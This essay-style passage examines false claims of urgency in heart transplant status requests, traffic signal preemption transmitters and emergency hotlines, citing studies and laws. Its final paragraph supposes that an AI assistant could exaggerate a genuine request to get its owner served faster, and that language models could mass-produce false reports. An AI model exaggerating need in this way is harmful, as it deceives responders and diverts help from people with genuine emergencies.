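The stricter rule took effect on 17 September 2025, according to the OPTN (2025), the national organ transplantation network. Centres must now show that intravenous drugs failed before they used the pump. When they ask to extend status 2, they must also show that the patient still can't manage without the pump. Emergencies are exempt.

The committee applied the same rule to other catheter-based devices so that centres couldn't switch from one to another. It exempted devices that require major surgery because it thought them too invasive for centres to use just to gain priority, which is the reasoning behind costly signals.

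Use of other devices had grown by then. Colvin and colleagues report that the number of recipients with a balloon pump peaked at 952 in 2021 and fell to 791 in 2024. By 2024, 1,103 recipients had an Impella, a small pump on a catheter, though part of that increase came from a change in how the network recorded devices. Centres had plenty of time to adapt to the 2018 system, because the new rule came almost seven years later.

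Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits, with a penalty if a board finds that the patient's condition did not justify the device. The board would have to assess a medical decision instead of checking a fact, so it could penalize a doctor for a reasonable judgement that it didn't share.

Scrutiny can change behaviour quickly. Anagnostides and colleagues report that organisations distributing organs bypassed the official order in 20 per cent of allocations in 2024 but 9 per cent by early 2026, after federal scrutiny began. Decisions to bypass the order didn't depend on claims of need, so the fall doesn't show how well audits would deter unnecessary treatment.

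### Priority first, review later

A centre can also request a higher status directly, by arguing that a patient is as urgent as others who already have it. The patient receives the status at once, and a regional board reviews the request later. If the board refuses, the patient loses the status unless the centre appeals, and keeps it during any appeal.

Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, studied 30,369 adults who joined the heart transplant list between October 2018 and May 2025. Centres made status exception requests for 11,508 of them. Review boards approved 96.9 per cent of requests, but requests took a median of three days to reach a board. 3,007 patients, or 26 per cent of those with requests, received a heart before their request reached a board.

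The boards later refused the requests of 174 of these patients. Most of those who had received a heart in status 2 would otherwise have been in status 4 or 6. Ahn and colleagues had allocation records for 163 of the 174 hearts, and estimated that centres could have offered these hearts to 11,374 other candidates who ranked higher under the standard rules. Only 163 of them could have received one. By coincidence, 163 of the passed-over candidates died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks, but the study doesn't show that an earlier offer would have saved them.

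The board may refuse a request because it disagrees with the centre about how urgent the patient is, so a refusal doesn't prove that the centre lied. Approval doesn't prove high need either. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier research showing that patients with exceptions were less likely to die while waiting than those who had met the standard criteria.

The system weakens transplant centres' incentive to be honest because a patient keeps the heart even if the claim of urgency is refused after the operation. Only a penalty on the centre could then deter a false claim.

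Ahn and colleagues recommend reviewing requests before granting the status. That would prevent undeserved priority, but it would also delay patients whose claims are true. While requests were on their way to the boards, 124 patients died or became too ill for a transplant, even though they already had the higher status. A prior review would therefore have to take hours instead of days. A crossing manager would have perhaps a few seconds to review a claim, and it couldn't undo its decision after the car had gone through.

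### Green lights for private drivers

Many US traffic signals have sensors that turn the light green when an ambulance or fire engine sends infrared pulses. The Associated Press's *Traffic-Signal Change Devices a Concern* (2003) reported that these systems covered about 26,500 intersections in the country's 78 largest metropolitan areas. Transmitters had cost $650 to $1,000, but in January 2003 a Minnesota company began selling one for about $300. The company said it refused private buyers, but some of the cheaper devices and kits for building similar ones appeared on eBay, which then banned them.

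At that time, law enforcement agencies reported no problems, and the laws that followed were largely a response to what drivers might do. The Michigan Legislature's *Traffic Light Changers* (2004) describes one state's law as setting criminal penalties "before a dangerous situation arises". Unauthorised use carried up to two years in prison, or up to 15 if it caused a death. Critics agreed that the devices should be illegal but considered the penalties excessive, because the risk of a serious accident was reportedly very low.

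Virginia also acted in 2004. Under *Mobile infrared transmitters; demerit points not to be awarded*, a section of the Code of Virginia, a transmitter's presence in a car is enough to support a charge, without proof that it works. The section exempts a device that has no power source and is out of reach of everyone in the car. A federal ban followed on 10 August 2005, according to the U.S. Code's *Traffic signal preemption transmitters* (2015). Selling a transmitter to an unauthorised user is punishable by up to a year in prison, and unauthorised use by up to six months.

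At least one private driver has been caught using such a device. In 2006, police in Longmont, Colorado, fined a man $50 for changing traffic lights on his commute (Engadget, *Opticon-toting driver gets $50 fine for changing traffic light*, 2006). He had bought the transmitter on eBay for $100. Boing Boing (2006) reported that he had used it for two years and said it had "paid for itself". If he drove to work 250 days a year, the device and the fine together cost him about 30 cents a day. A small fine after years of successful use is unlikely to deter anyone.

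City engineers caught a driver who used a transmitter to change traffic lights because lights at certain intersections kept changing out of sequence, and they noticed the same white pickup each time. They didn't need to know why he was in a hurry. Someone who used a transmitter only occasionally, or on different routes, would have been harder to find. One case can't show how common the practice was. Because detection depended on repetition, a lack of other reports would be weak evidence that it was rare.

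Encryption can block unauthorised transmitters, but the Associated Press put the extra cost at about $2,500 per unit. Encryption also doesn't show whether an authorised driver has a real emergency, since an ambulance returning to its station could send the same valid signal as one carrying a patient. Virginia's exemption for emergency vehicles therefore applies only when they are responding to a call or operating in an emergency. Officials would need dispatch records as well as secure transmitters to enforce that condition.

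### Exaggerated calls for help

People who contact emergency services or public hotlines also have a reason to overstate their need. Laufer and Grupen (2022), in *Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing*, list "exaggerated reports" among the threats to such services. People who make these reports have a real reason to call but want a faster response, so they may declare an emergency, plead, use urgent language or invent details.

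Laufer and Grupen analysed 5,164 call logs from a US immigration hotline, focusing on spam from people trying to disrupt it, including reports of UFOs. Many of those messages were easy to recognise. The analysis did not measure exaggerated requests, which are harder to detect because most of their content may be true.

Language models could produce large numbers of false reports that resemble real ones. An AI assistant could also exaggerate a genuine request to get its owner served sooner. To measure how often assistants exaggerate, a service would have to identify which requests came from AI agents and compare the urgency they claimed with what responders found. It would also need to know what the owner told the assistant, because the assistant may only be passing on the owner's exaggeration.
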